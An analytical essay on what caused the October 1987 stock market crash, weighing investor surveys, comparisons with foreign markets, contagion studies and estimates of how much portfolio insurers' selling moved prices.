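Company executives did not behave as if their own businesses had become less valuable. Fortune cites a study by Nejat Seyhun, who examined share dealings by insiders at more than 6,000 companies from 1975 to 1988. In October 1987 insiders bought unusually large amounts of stock and sold unusually little, even at companies that were takeover targets. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in expected profits. It is weaker evidence about interest rates, because chief executives have no inside knowledge of them. The data are also monthly, so many of the purchases may have come after the crash, when shares were cheap.

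### Asking the investors

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, had been sending questionnaires to investors after large market falls since 1986, so he had one nearly ready when the market crashed. *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Shiller, 1987) reports four surveys, all mailed by five o'clock on Friday 23 October. Shiller sent 3,250 questionnaires and received 991 completed ones, a response rate of 32.8 per cent after allowing for wrong addresses.

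The two main samples were 2,000 wealthy individuals from a commercial mailing list, of whom 605 replied, and 1,000 investment managers from a professional directory, of whom 284 replied. Two pilot surveys each went to 125 individuals and received 51 replies. He posted the first early on the morning of the 19th, before that day's crash, to ask about the previous week.

In the main surveys, Shiller listed ten recent news items and asked respondents to rate how important each had been to them personally on 19 October, from 1 (completely unimportant) to 7 (very important). These are the average ratings for seven of the items.

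| News | Individuals | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 200-point fall in the Dow on Monday morning | 5.14 | 5.93 |
| Fall in share prices, 14 to 16 October | 4.54 | 5.23 |
| Treasury bond yields reaching 10.5 per cent | 4.27 | 5.57 |
| August trade deficit | 4.21 | 4.21 |
| Treasury Secretary's hint that the dollar should fall | 4.04 | 4.84 |
| American attack on the Iranian oil platform | 3.73 | 3.32 |
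| Producer prices | 3.26 | 3.17 |

Respondents seem to have taken some care, since they gave a low score to the producer price figures, which had been unremarkable. They also gave a low score to the attack on the platform, the best candidate for real news on the day itself. Both groups gave the fall in prices the highest score. In the second pilot, which asked about the 19th, 9 of 48 people said a story or rumour had given them a reason to buy or sell, and only 3 of them could name a genuine news story.

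Shiller also found that buyers and sellers gave the news similar ratings for importance. Institutions that bought on the 19th rated bond yields 5.84, and those that sold rated them 5.64. He took this as a sign that news had little to do with decisions to trade. It is weaker evidence about prices, because the comparison tests whether news explains who sold. If a rise in interest rates makes everybody value a share at 90 dollars instead of 100, the price will drop to 90, and the people who then buy and sell at 90 may have found the news equally important.

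Shiller's evidence on the tax bill has a similar gap. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) objects to the task force's choice of trigger because none of the 605 individuals and only three of the 284 institutions mentioned the bill. The bill was not on his list, so respondents could mention it only by writing it in under "other", and only 90 individuals and 55 institutions wrote anything there. Most investors also had no need to follow the bill. If specialists sold takeover stocks because of it and everyone else reacted to the falling market, the survey answers would be the same.

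### Reasons, memories and theories

People can usually say with some accuracy what they did. The institutions in the survey checked prices 35 times on average on the 19th, and 43 per cent of their managers reported symptoms of anxiety such as sweaty palms or a rapid pulse. People have more trouble knowing why they acted, and the managers could only guess, like everybody else, why the market fell.

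One of Shiller's own questions shows how unreliable such answers can be. He asked investors whether they would have judged the market or traded very differently if prices had not dropped but all the other news had been the same. He expected them to confirm that they had been reacting to falling prices, but only 18 per cent of individuals and 34 per cent of institutions said yes, although the same people had rated the price falls as the most important news. Shiller wondered whether the question, which asked people what they would have done in a hypothetical situation, had been too subtle.

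Respondents' memories may also be unreliable. In the survey, 72 per cent of individuals and 84 per cent of institutions recalled thinking on 12 October that the market was overpriced. Shiller warned that the crash may have influenced these recollections, and his trading figures allow a rough check. In the month before 12 October, institutions that reduced their holdings outnumbered those that increased them by four to one, which fits their answers. But nearly twice as many individuals had increased their holdings as had reduced them. They may have believed shares were overpriced and hoped to sell before prices fell, as one institution admitted doing, or they may have formed that belief only after the crash.

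Very few of the respondents had sold on the 19th. From the percentages, there were about 13 individual sellers and 37 institutional ones. The 54 per cent of individual sellers who, Shiller reports, had caught fear from other people were therefore seven investors.

The task force's survey is a partial check because it reached a different group and asked about the two declines separately. Respondents gave fundamental factors 77 per cent of first-place rankings for the week before the crash, against 20 per cent for the 19th. For that week, the fundamental causes they named most often were rising interest rates, the trade and budget deficits, and an overvalued market. The tax bill was not among the top five, although respondents could write in any answer. The professionals' opinions therefore favour Fortune's explanation over Mitchell and Netter's.

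These answers came in up to seven weeks after the crash, when respondents had already read a great deal about program trading. Shiller's respondents had less time to absorb other people's theories. Answers also varied by type of respondent. Among mutual funds, some of which had been very large sellers themselves, 88 per cent put portfolio insurance among the three most important technical causes, compared with only 29 per cent of a mixed group of regulators, exchanges, trade associations and academics. Neither survey can establish what moved prices, but both make it doubtful that investors sold on the 19th because of something they had learned that day about the economy.

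### Counting users and counting dollars

Shiller called portfolio insurance "the tip of the iceberg". About 10 per cent of both individuals and institutions had a policy of limiting losses, such as selling at a price set in advance, while only 5.5 per cent of institutions used portfolio insurance. Among those who sold on the 19th, the share with such a policy was close to 40 per cent for individuals and 20 per cent for institutions. Investors can follow a rule much like portfolio insurance by hand, and tens of thousands of them doing so would amplify a decline without automation.

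Only about five individuals and seven institutions among the sellers had such a policy. The question about loss-limiting policies also listed portfolio insurance as one of them, so the 10 per cent of institutions with a policy probably includes most of the 5.5 per cent that used portfolio insurance. If so, more than half of the institutions with any rule for cutting losses were using portfolio insurance.

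A count of users also gives every investor equal weight. In a hypothetical market, five institutions use portfolio insurance on $10 billion of stock each, and ten use simple stop-loss rules on $100 million each. If every institution sells a fifth of its stock after a fall, the five insured funds sell $10 billion in total and the ten stop-loss users sell $200 million. The real market was similarly lopsided, since three insurers made most of the strategy's futures sales on 19 October. Shiller acknowledged that he had not weighted his results by investor size, so his survey can show that many people followed similar rules but not how much they sold.

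The but-for test requires knowing how much more insured funds sold than they would have without portfolio insurance. The dollar figures measure only how much they sold, a weakness Shiller pointed out the following year. He argued that many of these funds would have cut their losses anyway, because portfolio insurance only turned an old habit into a formula. Hayne Leland, one of its inventors, had written in 1980 that rules of thumb such as "run with your winners, cut your losses" came close to the best strategy for some investors.

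The task force's survey of pension funds offers some evidence against this. Eleven of the eighty funds that replied had portfolio insurance in place on 19 October. Of the uninsured funds that answered the question, about three-quarters took no action to protect their shares that day, and 17 per cent sold. The insured funds also had more to sell, with 56 per cent of their assets in shares at the end of September, against an average of 46 per cent for all eighty. If the insured funds would otherwise have behaved like the rest, most of them would have taken no action. But funds that bought insurance may already have been more nervous, so the uninsured funds are an imperfect guide to how they would have behaved without it.

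## Markets abroad that fell without computer trading

Another problem with using uninsured pension funds as a comparison is that they owned shares in the same market as the insured funds and faced the same falling prices. Foreign stock markets seem to avoid this problem. Few of them had much portfolio insurance, so they could serve as a control group. If they fell as far as New York did, computer-guided selling looks much less important.

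Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 national markets over the whole of October. Nineteen fell by more than 20 per cent. The American fall was the fifth smallest in local currency, but it ranked 11th of the 23 in a common currency because the dollar was losing value, which made falls abroad smaller in dollars. For example, a share that drops 20 per cent in German marks while the mark gains 5 per cent against the dollar drops only 16 per cent in dollars.

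The table gives some of Roll's dollar figures, which McGraw Hill's *Two Mysterious Crashes*, a teaching text, reproduces.

| Market | Change in October 1987, per cent, in dollars |
|---|---|
| Hong Kong | −45.8 |
| Australia | −44.9 |
| Mexico | −37.6 |
| Canada | −22.9 |
| United Kingdom | −22.1 |
| United States | −21.6 |
| Germany | −17.1 |
| Japan | −7.7 |
| Austria | −5.8 |

Dwyer and Hafer's *Are National Stock Markets Linked?* puts the average fall for all 23 markets at 24.6 per cent, slightly more than the American fall.

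### Beta and the features of exchanges

Roll then looked for features that could explain why some markets fell further than others. He used regression, which finds the straight line that best relates one quantity to another. For a yes-or-no feature, the line's slope is the difference between two averages. If countries with official specialists had fallen 20 per cent on average and the rest 27 (invented figures), the slope would be 7 percentage points, with the smaller fall in countries that had specialists.

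When Roll tested the markets' features one at a time, computer-directed trading, official specialists, price limits and margin requirements were each associated with smaller falls. Continuous auctions, in which trading goes on throughout the day instead of at set times, and automated quotations were each associated with larger falls. In multiple regressions, which estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, several of the features, including price limits and margin requirements, no longer had a significant effect.

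Roll's own explanation was that each market had responded in its usual way to a worldwide movement. The measure of that usual response is beta, the slope in

country's return = a + beta × world return

Roll used monthly returns from the start of 1981 to September 1987 to estimate each market's beta, the percentage it typically moved when the world index moved 1 per cent. In a worldwide fall of 20 per cent, a market with a beta of 1.5 would be expected to fall about 30 per cent, and one with a beta of 0.5 about 10 per cent. Beta predicted the October falls far better than any feature of the exchanges did. A feature could still have contributed by raising a market's beta, but only continuous auctions had even a marginal effect of that kind.

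### The case for clearing program trading

McGraw Hill asks why prices fell worldwide if portfolio insurers were the main culprits. In full, the argument runs:

1. Portfolio insurance was large in the United States and small or absent elsewhere.
2. If it had caused the crash, markets without it should have fallen much less.
3. Those markets fell about as much as the American one, or more.
4. So portfolio insurance did not cause the crash.

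The claim about where portfolio insurance existed is largely sound. The Bank of England's *The equity market crash* (1988) reports that investors in Tokyo had no equivalent to New York's hedging with index futures. Roll's regressions are less suited to the argument, because "computer-directed trading" is a broader category than portfolio insurance.

Whether other markets fell as much as the American one depends on the countries and dates chosen. Six markets, Mexico and five in Asia and the Pacific, fell by more than 35 per cent in dollars. The remaining foreign markets fell by an average of 18.6 per cent, which makes the American fall look slightly worse than normal. With only 23 observations, a few neighbouring markets that fell together can determine whether a feature of exchanges looks protective.

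The dates matter because Roll's month ends on 31 October. New York hit its low on the 19th and then recovered some of the loss, while most other markets went on falling. At their lowest points, New York, London and Paris were each 34 per cent below their levels of 5 October, Frankfurt was 40 per cent below, and Tokyo 19. The Bank of England also compared prices on 5 October with those at the end of the year:

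| Change measured in | London | New York | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local currency | −28.2 | −26.6 | −17.1 |
| Dollars | −16.9 | −26.6 | +0.3 |

In dollars, New York did much worse than the other two markets. The claim that the American fall was unusually mild is therefore true for October in local currency, but not for other reasonable comparisons. The weaker claim that many markets without portfolio insurance fell by comparable amounts is true whichever dates are chosen.

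If the argument fails, it fails at the second step, because markets without portfolio insurance should have fallen much less only if events in New York did not affect them. Beta cannot show whether they did, because the regression takes the worldwide fall as given. Suppose world prices drop 20 per cent. Markets with betas of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 will lose about 10, 20 and 30 per cent, whether the cause is a change in interest rates everywhere or mechanical selling in New York that frightened investors everywhere. Beta explains why Australia lost more than Austria, but either cause would produce that pattern.

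### Which market fell first

Selling that spread from the United States could not explain a crash that began abroad. Roll found that the steep declines on 19 October began in Asian markets other than Japan, followed by several European markets, North America and finally Japan. Hong Kong lost 11 per cent before New York opened. The presidential task force itself wrote that the apparent Wall Street collapse was partly due to simultaneous developments in other financial centres.

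If the account starts two weeks before 19 October, New York appears to have led the decline. The Bank of England dates the downturn to 6 October, when the Dow fell 3.5 per cent, London fell 1 per cent and Tokyo rose. Tokyo reached a record high on the 14th, the day New York's steep decline began. Roll notes that most markets fell late that week, though less severely than on the 19th. New York lost over 10 per cent from the 14th to the 16th. Its Friday session began after Asian exchanges had closed for the week, so Monday was their first chance to react to Friday's loss, which was then the Dow's largest one-day loss in points.

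Friday's storm had kept London's dealers from responding to the end of Thursday's session in New York or to any of Friday's, and the Dow lost nearly 7 per cent over that period. London's 11 per cent fall on Monday was partly a delayed response to those losses.

Portfolio insurers had already sold about $3.6 billion of futures during New York's three days of losses, so even the Asian falls on Monday morning may have been a response to prices that their selling had helped to lower. Most of Hong Kong's loss came after Monday the 19th. The market fell 11 per cent that day, before officials closed it, which leaves a further 39 per cent to account for its loss over the month. The early falls in Asia and London probably made New York's opening worse in turn, so it would also be a mistake to trace the whole crash to New York.

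### How a fall crosses a border

Some of the links between markets were direct. Fidelity, for example, sold shares in London before New York opened. In Tokyo, foreigners seem to have been the main sellers, and their net sales of Japanese shares rose from less than $2 billion in September to about $13 billion in October.

Prices can also spread a fall without any cross-border trading. King and Wadhwani (1989), in *Transmission of Volatility between Stock Markets*, asked why almost all markets fell together when their countries' economies differed so much. In their model of "contagion", an investor in London sees New York fall but cannot tell why. The fall may reflect news that matters in Britain too, or it may be a local mistake. The sensible response is to mark British shares down by part of the fall. With a simple version of this reasoning, the right part is

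V(shared) / (V(shared) + V(local))

where V(shared) is the variance of New York's movements that comes from news relevant to both countries, and V(local) the variance from everything else. If the two are equal, London should follow half of every move. Then if mechanical selling alone pushes New York down 20 per cent, London drops 10, although no British investor has used a computer or made an error of logic. Hourly prices from New York, London and Tokyo over eight months around the crash supported the model, and the links strengthened as volatility rose.

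Shared news can produce nearly the same pattern of price falls as one market copying another. von Furstenberg and Jeon (1989), in *International Stock Price Movements*, point out that exchanges in different time zones can only register the same news in turn. If a report at two in the afternoon in New York is equally bad for American and Japanese companies, prices fall in New York that afternoon and in Tokyo the next morning. Tokyo then appears to have copied New York, even though both markets fell because of the report.

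Tokyo's behaviour in October helps to separate the two explanations. The American trade figures and the rise in bond yields were public by the 14th and 15th. If they had been equally bad news for Japanese shares, Tokyo should have fallen before the weekend. It did not fall until Monday, when it lost 2.3 per cent. On Tuesday, after New York's crash, it lost 14.9 per cent. New information about the Japanese economy can hardly explain that pattern.

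Shiller, Fumiko Konya and Yoshiro Tsutsui asked Japanese institutions what they had been thinking on that Tuesday. On Shiller's seven-point scale, the institutions rated the crash in New York and London at 6.73 and the morning's fall in Tokyo at 6.27. All but one said they had expected the New York crash to push Japanese prices down. They also rated several pieces of American economic news above 5, higher than American institutions had. About 11 per cent had a policy of limiting losses, much the same as in Shiller's American survey, so some Japanese institutions had rules for selling into a fall even though Japan had no American-style portfolio insurance.

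These answers support the view that New York's crash was the immediate cause of Tokyo's. But the survey was small, with 52 replies to 114 questionnaires, and it was conducted four months later, when the accepted explanation was already well known. Only six respondents had mainly sold on the day, and 78 per cent had not traded at all. If foreigners did most of the selling, the survey largely missed the sellers whose motives mattered.

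### Links in ordinary times

Statistical studies leave little doubt that the markets were connected, though their findings differ on how much that connection changed in October. Dwyer and Hafer counted the days from July 1987 to January 1988 on which the American, British, German and Japanese markets all moved in the same direction. They found 36, compared with about 19 expected by chance.

*International Transmission of Stock Market Movements* (Eun and Shim, 1989) estimated how each of nine markets responded to earlier movements in all of them. Unexpected American movements spread rapidly to the other markets, and no single foreign market explained much of the American movements. *The Effect of the 1987 Stock Crash on International Financial Integration* (Hamao, Masulis and Ng, 1991) examined volatility, the size of price movements in either direction. Unusual volatility in New York led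 to more volatility in Tokyo before, during and after the crash, but the study found no significant effect of Tokyo on New York until after the crash. It found no significant effect of New York's volatility on London's, but London's effect on New York grew in October, perhaps partly because the two exchanges' hours overlap.

Von Furstenberg and Jeon found that a market's response to the latest surprises abroad rose from about a tenth of the size of those surprises before the crash to about three-tenths after it. They excluded 15 to 20 October, so their finding is better evidence of how the crash changed investors' habits than of how it spread.

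The MIT economists Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon objected to the common practice of treating a rise in the correlation between markets as contagion, because correlations rise in a crisis even if the link between the markets stays the same. Suppose London always moves by 0.3 of New York's move plus a local movement with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. If New York's standard deviation is also 1 per cent, the correlation is 0.29. If New York's rises to 5 per cent, the correlation becomes 0.83, even though the 0.3 is unchanged. After correcting for this effect, Forbes and Rigobon found virtually no contagion in 1987, only "interdependence".

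The paper uses "contagion" to mean that links between markets grew stronger in the crisis, so finding none does not support Roll's comparison. If New York's movements affect foreign markets even in the ordinary way, those markets are a compromised control group.

Roll came to accept part of the objection in *Price volatility, international market links, and their implications for regulatory policies* (1989). He still thought that the similarity of the falls cast doubt on any cause peculiar to one country, but King and Wadhwani's argument led him to concede that an origin in one country "cannot be entirely ruled out". He added that high trading costs might keep national prices from moving together except in volatile periods, so correlations could rise in those periods without contagion.

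### Comparing connected markets

The damage to the comparison is easy to calculate. Let x be the extra fall that mechanical selling caused in New York, and c the fraction of it that spread to another market. The difference between the two markets is then

x − cx = (1 − c)x

Suppose computer trading deepened New York's fall by 10 percentage points, and another market fell by an extra 0.8 points for each of those points. If the two markets would otherwise have fallen equally, New York would fall only 2 points further, a difference nobody could detect among countries whose losses ranged from 6 to 46 per cent. If the other market instead fell by more than one extra point for each extra point in New York, because it overreacted or had a high beta, it would fall further than New York, and computer trading would appear to have protected the country that had it. Roll's single-variable result is therefore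 compatible with computer trading having made the crash worse everywhere.

A market that New York barely influenced would be a better control, but whatever insulates a market can also change how its prices fall. Bertero and Mayer, in *Structure and Performance*, also studied 23 countries and found no general relation between a market's structure and its losses. Trading halts and controls on residents' capital may have slowed dealing in some of these countries, and a market can look insulated for a few days because its investors are unable to sell.

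The foreign markets are still useful evidence about what a crash requires. Tokyo lost 15 per cent in a day without hedging in index futures, and Hong Kong lost nearly half its value in a month without much portfolio insurance. Even if both were reacting to New York, Hong Kong fell about twice as far as the American market, so investors there must have amplified the decline by other means, and American investors could have done the same.

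The lack of a quick recovery abroad also counts against explaining the whole worldwide loss as a mechanical error that spread from New York. If foreign investors had copied such an error, their markets should have recovered once New York began to correct it. Instead, London drifted down until 9 November. Some of this decline had local causes, including rumours about dealers' solvency and a huge sale of BP shares, but at the end of December London was still 28 per cent below its level of 5 October and Tokyo 17 per cent below. If a burst of selling by American pension funds had been the only cause, ten weeks would have been long enough for investors to realise it.

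## Whether portfolio insurers sold enough to move the market

The presidential task force counted what portfolio insurers sold but did not estimate price impact, the price change that a given amount of buying or selling causes. Economists have since estimated that the insurers' sales should have lowered prices by anywhere from about 0.3 per cent to about 17 per cent.

### One share in 500

Leland and Rubinstein (1988), in *Comments on the Market Crash*, defended the strategy that they had invented and that their firm sold. On 19 October, they pointed out, insurers sold only 0.2 per cent of the American stock market, or one share in every 500. The task force's figures give the same proportion, with sales of $5.8 billion in a market worth roughly $2.9 trillion that morning. If those sales caused a 20 per cent fall, the elasticity of demand was

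percentage of extra stock that buyers took / percentage fall in price = 0.2 / 20 = 0.01

With an elasticity of 1, investors would hold 1 per cent more stock if prices fell 1 per cent, and the insurers' sales would have lowered prices by only 0.2 per cent. Leland and Rubinstein found an elasticity of 0.01 hard to believe for a market often called one of the most liquid in the world.

Merton Miller, who had led the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's panel, wrote in 1991 that no study of share prices suggested they had to fall about 30 per cent for buyers to absorb another 1 or 2 per cent of the shares. Michael Brennan and Eduardo Schwartz used a model of a competitive market in 1989 to estimate that the insurers' sales would have had about a hundredth of the effect needed to explain the crash.

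A rough calculation shows why such models give small numbers. Suppose investors require an extra 6 per cent a year for bearing the risk of the stock market, and that this premium rises in proportion to the amount of stock they hold. Insurers sold about 0.63 per cent of the market over the whole crash. Holding that much more stock raises the required premium from 6 to about 6.04 per cent. A price cut of 0.04 per cent is then enough to compensate buyers who expect to keep the extra stock for a year, and a cut of less than 0.4 per cent is enough for those who expect to keep it for ten years.

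The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms published a version of this argument about the 1929 crash. Late that year, many investors who had bought shares with borrowed money had to sell. The task force's staff estimated that these sales came to at most 8 per cent of all stock, while prices fell 28 per cent. The implied elasticity was 0.3, which the staff called "beyond the bound of reasonable estimates".

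| Sales | Per cent of the market | Fall in prices, per cent | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sales, late 1929 | 8 | 28 | 0.3 |
| Miller's figures for 1987 | 1 to 2 | 30 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Portfolio insurers, whole crash | 0.63 | 32 | 0.02 |
| Portfolio insurers, 19 October | 0.2 | 20 | 0.01 |

If the 1929 figure of 0.3 is unreasonable, the 1987 figure of 0.02 is far more so, and the same test would clear the portfolio insurers whom the task force blamed. But in its main report, the task force drew the opposite conclusion, treating the small volume of trading behind a trillion-dollar loss as a reason to suspect market mechanisms. One possible defence of treating the two crashes differently is that the 1929 figure covers three months, which gave new buyers time to arrive, while the 1987 crash took less than a week.

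One general weakness of the elasticity argument is that buyers need time to respond. The owners of most American shares did not trade that week, so the relevant buyers were the few who were watching prices, had cash and were willing to use it at once, and their money was running out. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a sociologist's history of financial models, reports that New York's specialists had used up two-thirds of their capital by Monday's close, and that banks were refusing credit to trading firms with heavy losses. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe how such a shortage can reinforce itself. Dealers who lose money trade less, which makes the market harder to trade in. Lenders then demand larger deposits, and dealers have to cut back again.

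Another weakness is that the evidence for high elasticities came from the shares of individual companies. Researchers had studied, for example, how a share price changed when a company joined or left the S&P 500. If heavy selling makes Ford cheap, investors can sell General Motors to buy it. But investors who think the whole market has become cheap have no similar asset to sell and must use cash or sell bonds.

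The argument would also rule out every other group of sellers as the cause of the crash, including mutual funds and frightened individuals. With an elasticity of 1, a 30 per cent fall would require net sales of about 30 per cent of all shares, and only 3 per cent changed hands. If so, prices must have dropped because investors revised what they thought shares were worth, but nobody has found news on 19 October that would justify such a revision.

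Leland and Rubinstein recognized this difficulty. They thought the crash could plausibly be explained by a panic or by the trades of a few large sellers, and wrote that if either explanation was right, "we must strongly reject the standard model". Their arithmetic relies on that model to show that the insurers' sales were harmless, so it can't be used to clear the insurers if the model is rejected.

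### Plans that other traders could not see

One reason to give up the standard model was in print before the crash. In August 1987, Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, argued that copying a put option by trading differs from buying a real one because other people cannot see the plan. When many investors want protection, the price of real puts rises, which discourages some of them from buying it. Everyone can also see from the high price that a lot of stock will come up for sale if the market falls, and traders with spare cash learn that they may soon be able to buy cheaply. A fund that follows a trading rule gives no such signal. It also doesn't know the true cost of its own insurance, which depends on how many others plan to sell at the same time.

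Grossman's model has three dates:

1. Some fraction of investors adopt portfolio insurance. At the same time, traders who profit from temporary price swings decide how much cash to keep available, without knowing that fraction.
2. News arrives and the insured investors trade. The price depends on how much they sell and how much cash is waiting.
3. The price returns to the level that the news justifies.

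Suppose that after bad news the insurers will sell either $2 billion or $10 billion of stock, and that traders think the two equally likely. The traders might keep $6 billion in cash ready to buy. If the insurers then sell $10 billion, the last $4 billion has no buyer until the price drops far enough to attract people who had other plans for their money. If the traders had known, they could have kept more cash ready, and the same sales would have lowered the price less. In this model, the effect on the price depends on the difference between actual and expected sales, which can be large compared with the waiting cash even when it is tiny compared with the whole market.

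Applying this to October 1987 raises two problems. First, Grossman himself described the price effects of portfolio insurance at the time as "minuscule" compared with what would happen if half of all pension fund managers adopted it. Second, estimates of the amount of insured stock were available before the crash, so the total was not much of a secret. Traders knew less about when the insurers would sell and how closely they would follow their formulas, and even the insurers' clients were undecided on those points.

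In *Program Trading and Market Volatility*, Grossman (1988) also compared ten months of daily market data and found no relation between the amount of program trading and market volatility. This counts against the idea that program trading regularly makes prices unstable. But it provides little evidence about portfolio insurance in a crash, because program trading includes index arbitrage and other strategies, and his own theory predicts trouble mainly on the rare days when insurers sell much more than traders had prepared for.

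### Taking mechanical sales for informed ones

Leland later helped build a model in which his own strategy, portfolio insurance, could cause a crash. Traditional models could not explain how so little selling caused so large a fall, so *Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) dropped the assumption that buyers know why others are selling.

Most investors in their model have no inside knowledge of companies, so they learn from prices. When the price drops without an obvious reason, they suspect that someone sold because of bad news they haven't heard. They lower their estimate of the stock's value and become less willing to buy. A portfolio insurer's sale contains no news, but buyers who can't tell who sold respond as if it might. The price falls further, the insurers' formulas call for more sales, and buyers again suspect bad news.

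A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a sale would by itself lower the price by 1 per cent. Let k be the part of any fall that buyers put down to bad news, and h the further fall that insurers' new sales cause for each 1 per cent drop. The total fall x is then

x = 1 + kx + hx, so x = 1 / (1 − k − h)

If k is 0.8 and h is 0.1, the price falls by 10 per cent instead of 1. If the insurers announce their sales in advance and buyers believe them, k is zero and the price falls by only 1.1 per cent. As the sum of k and h approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit. At that point the price can no longer settle slightly lower and has to jump down to a level where other buyers come in. Gennotte and Leland found that such jumps can happen with relatively little hedging.

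Their model shows that small mechanical sales can cause a crash, but not that they did so in 1987. In the simplified version, sales that directly lower prices by 0.63 per cent cause a fall of 32 per cent only if buyers attribute 98 per cent of every fall to bad news. That assumption is implausible for traders who had spent the weekend talking about how much the insurers still had to sell, though more plausible for investors in general, who could see prices falling but could not tell which orders came from a formula. The model also suggests that prices should have recovered once everyone learned who had been selling, but most of the loss remained after the task force published the insurers' sales in January 1988.

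Before the crash, some brokers were announcing sales in advance, a practice called "sunshine trading". According to Grossman, a broker would tell the market that large orders were coming at a set time, so that buyers could bring money or customers to the trading floor. The risk is that traders will sell first instead of preparing to buy, as many apparently did in October when they expected large sales on the Monday. An announcement is more useful than a rumour because it gives the size and time of the sale and makes clear that the seller has no bad news. The insurers could not have given a firm figure the weekend before the crash, because the amount they had to sell under their formulas depended on how far prices would fall.

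### Simulated markets with insurers in them

Kim and Markowitz studied the question in 1989 by simulating a market on a computer. *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, a review by Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues, describes the simulation and reports a rerun of it. Every investor starts with $100,000, half in stock and half in cash. One group, the rebalancers, tries to keep that even split, so they buy when prices fall. The other group uses constant-proportion portfolio insurance with a floor of $75,000 and a multiplier of 2, so they sell when prices fall. Investors review their holdings every five days on average, and random deposits and withdrawals of cash keep the market moving.

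Samanidou and colleagues ran the simulation with 150 investors. Prices swung more widely and trading was generally heavier when 50 or 75 of them were insurers than when none were. The proportion matters because insurers sell when prices fall, while rebalancers buy. After a 10 per cent fall from the starting position, each insurer wants to sell $5,000 of stock and each rebalancer wants to buy $2,500. With 50 insurers and 100 rebalancers, the amounts they want to sell and buy are equal for a fall of any size. If more of the 150 are insurers, a fall in price makes investors want to sell more stock than others want to buy.

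In 1987, portfolio insurance covered between 2 and 3 per cent of American stock, far below the third at which insurers outweigh rebalancers in the simulation. If all other investors had behaved like the rebalancers, they could easily have bought everything the insurers sold. But few real investors adjust their holdings within a week. Under the simulation's rules, insurers with 3 per cent of the market would outweigh the quick rebalancers if the latter held less than 6 per cent, which is quite possible. The answer under these rules therefore depends on how many buyers acted quickly, which nobody knows for 1987.

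The model has other faults. With many insurers, prices move in regular cycles unlike those of any real market. Many investors also go bankrupt. In one run that began with 75 insurers, 67 had lost everything after 6,500 simulated days, and volatility dropped because so few were left to trade. The random withdrawals seem to be partly responsible, since allowing slightly larger deposits greatly reduced bankruptcies. No investor in the simulation has an opinion about what the stock is worth, so none of them buys in the belief that it is underpriced.

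### A formula for price impact

In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023), Kyle and Obizhaeva tried to estimate the price impact directly. Their data on insurers' sales come from the task force's report, and Kyle discloses on the study's first page that he served on the task force's staff.

Their main idea is that markets run at different speeds. They measure speed in "business time", which advances with each "bet", a new decision by an investor to buy or sell a large amount. Bets on a company near the bottom of the S&P 500 might arrive every four minutes, while bets on the whole American market now arrive about once a second. One day in the whole market therefore contains as much business time as 225 days in the single stock. Selling 5 per cent of one day's trading in index futures is then comparable to selling 5 per cent of the smaller stock's trading every day for 225 days, which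 would likely lower its price.

Their formula for the impact of a sale is

x = 0.0005 × (D / $40 million)^(1/3) × (σ / 0.02)^(4/3) × Q / (0.01 × V)

predicted fall = 1 − e^(−x)

Here Q is the value of the sale, V is the value of a normal day's trading, D is V converted to 2005 dollars, and σ is the daily volatility of prices. For a benchmark stock with $40 million of daily trading and 2 per cent volatility, the first two brackets equal 1, and selling 1 per cent of a day's trading lowers the price by 0.05 per cent.

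For 1987, Kyle and Obizhaeva treated stocks and futures as one market. Portfolio insurers sold $10.48 billion of futures and $3.27 billion of stock, or $13.75 billion in all. In the month before the crash, trading averaged $20.57 billion a day and daily volatility was 1.35 per cent.

| Step | Calculation | Fall, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of a day's trading in the benchmark stock | 66.8 × 0.05 | 3.3 |
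| Allow for the larger volume of the whole market | × 9.25 | 30.9 |
| Allow for its lower volatility | × 0.59 | 18.3 |
| Apply the fall continuously to a shrinking price | 1 − e^(−0.183) | 16.8 |

Kyle and Obizhaeva's published estimate is that portfolio insurers' sales would have lowered prices by 16.77 per cent. The Dow fell 32 per cent from its level before the crash to its low on Tuesday 20 October. Kyle and Obizhaeva compare both numbers with a "conventional" estimate that assumes an elasticity of 1, under which the sales would have lowered prices by only 0.63 per cent.

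By this measure, the 1987 market ran about 66 times as fast as the benchmark stock, so the insurers' sales were like selling 44 full days' trading in that stock. Prices also move less between bets when bets arrive quickly. After adjusting for both the faster pace and the smaller price moves, the impact of selling a given fraction of a day's trading is about five and a half times as large as in the benchmark stock.

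### How far the estimate stretches

Kyle and Obizhaeva derived the 0.0005 in the formula from more than 400,000 orders that investors placed between 2001 and 2005 when moving portfolios from one manager to another. These orders are suitable because the people trading usually had no new information about the stocks. Applying the result to 1987 means extending it back at least fourteen years, from single stocks to the whole market, and from orders averaging 4.2 per cent of a day's trading to sales of 67 per cent.

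The last of these steps matters most. The formula is linear, so a sale twice as large has twice the impact (before the final step). Many studies of large trades instead find that impact grows with the square root of the sale's size, so a sale must be four times as large to have twice the impact. A square-root formula fitted to the same orders predicts a fall of only 1.3 per cent for 1987. The adjustment for business time also cancels out of that version, so market speed alone cannot explain the crash. Kyle and Obizhaeva report that the square-root version fits individual stocks somewhat better overall. The linear version fits slightly better for the largest 1 per cent of orders in the most actively traded stocks. Those orders are the closest cases to a crash, but they are still far smaller.

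Even with the linear formula, 16.77 per cent is their highest estimate for 1987. Using volume and volatility from longer periods before the crash lowers it to as little as 11.87 per cent. Using the insurers' net sales gives between 9.71 and 13.78 per cent, and treating stocks and futures as separate markets gives between 9.09 and 14.11 per cent.

Other assumptions would raise the predicted impact. The formula uses the volatility that traders expect, and after three days of steep losses they surely expected more than they had in September. If expected volatility had doubled, the predicted impact of the same sales would be about 37 per cent, more than prices fell in the whole crash. The formula also assumes that sellers trade at a normal pace, and Kyle and Obizhaeva think that faster selling pushes prices down further for a time.

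They tested the formula on four other sudden falls in which someone was known to have sold a large amount.

| Event | Seller | Actual fall, per cent | Predicted fall, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | Investors who had borrowed to buy | 25 | 46.4 |
| October 1987 | Portfolio insurers | 32 | 16.8 |
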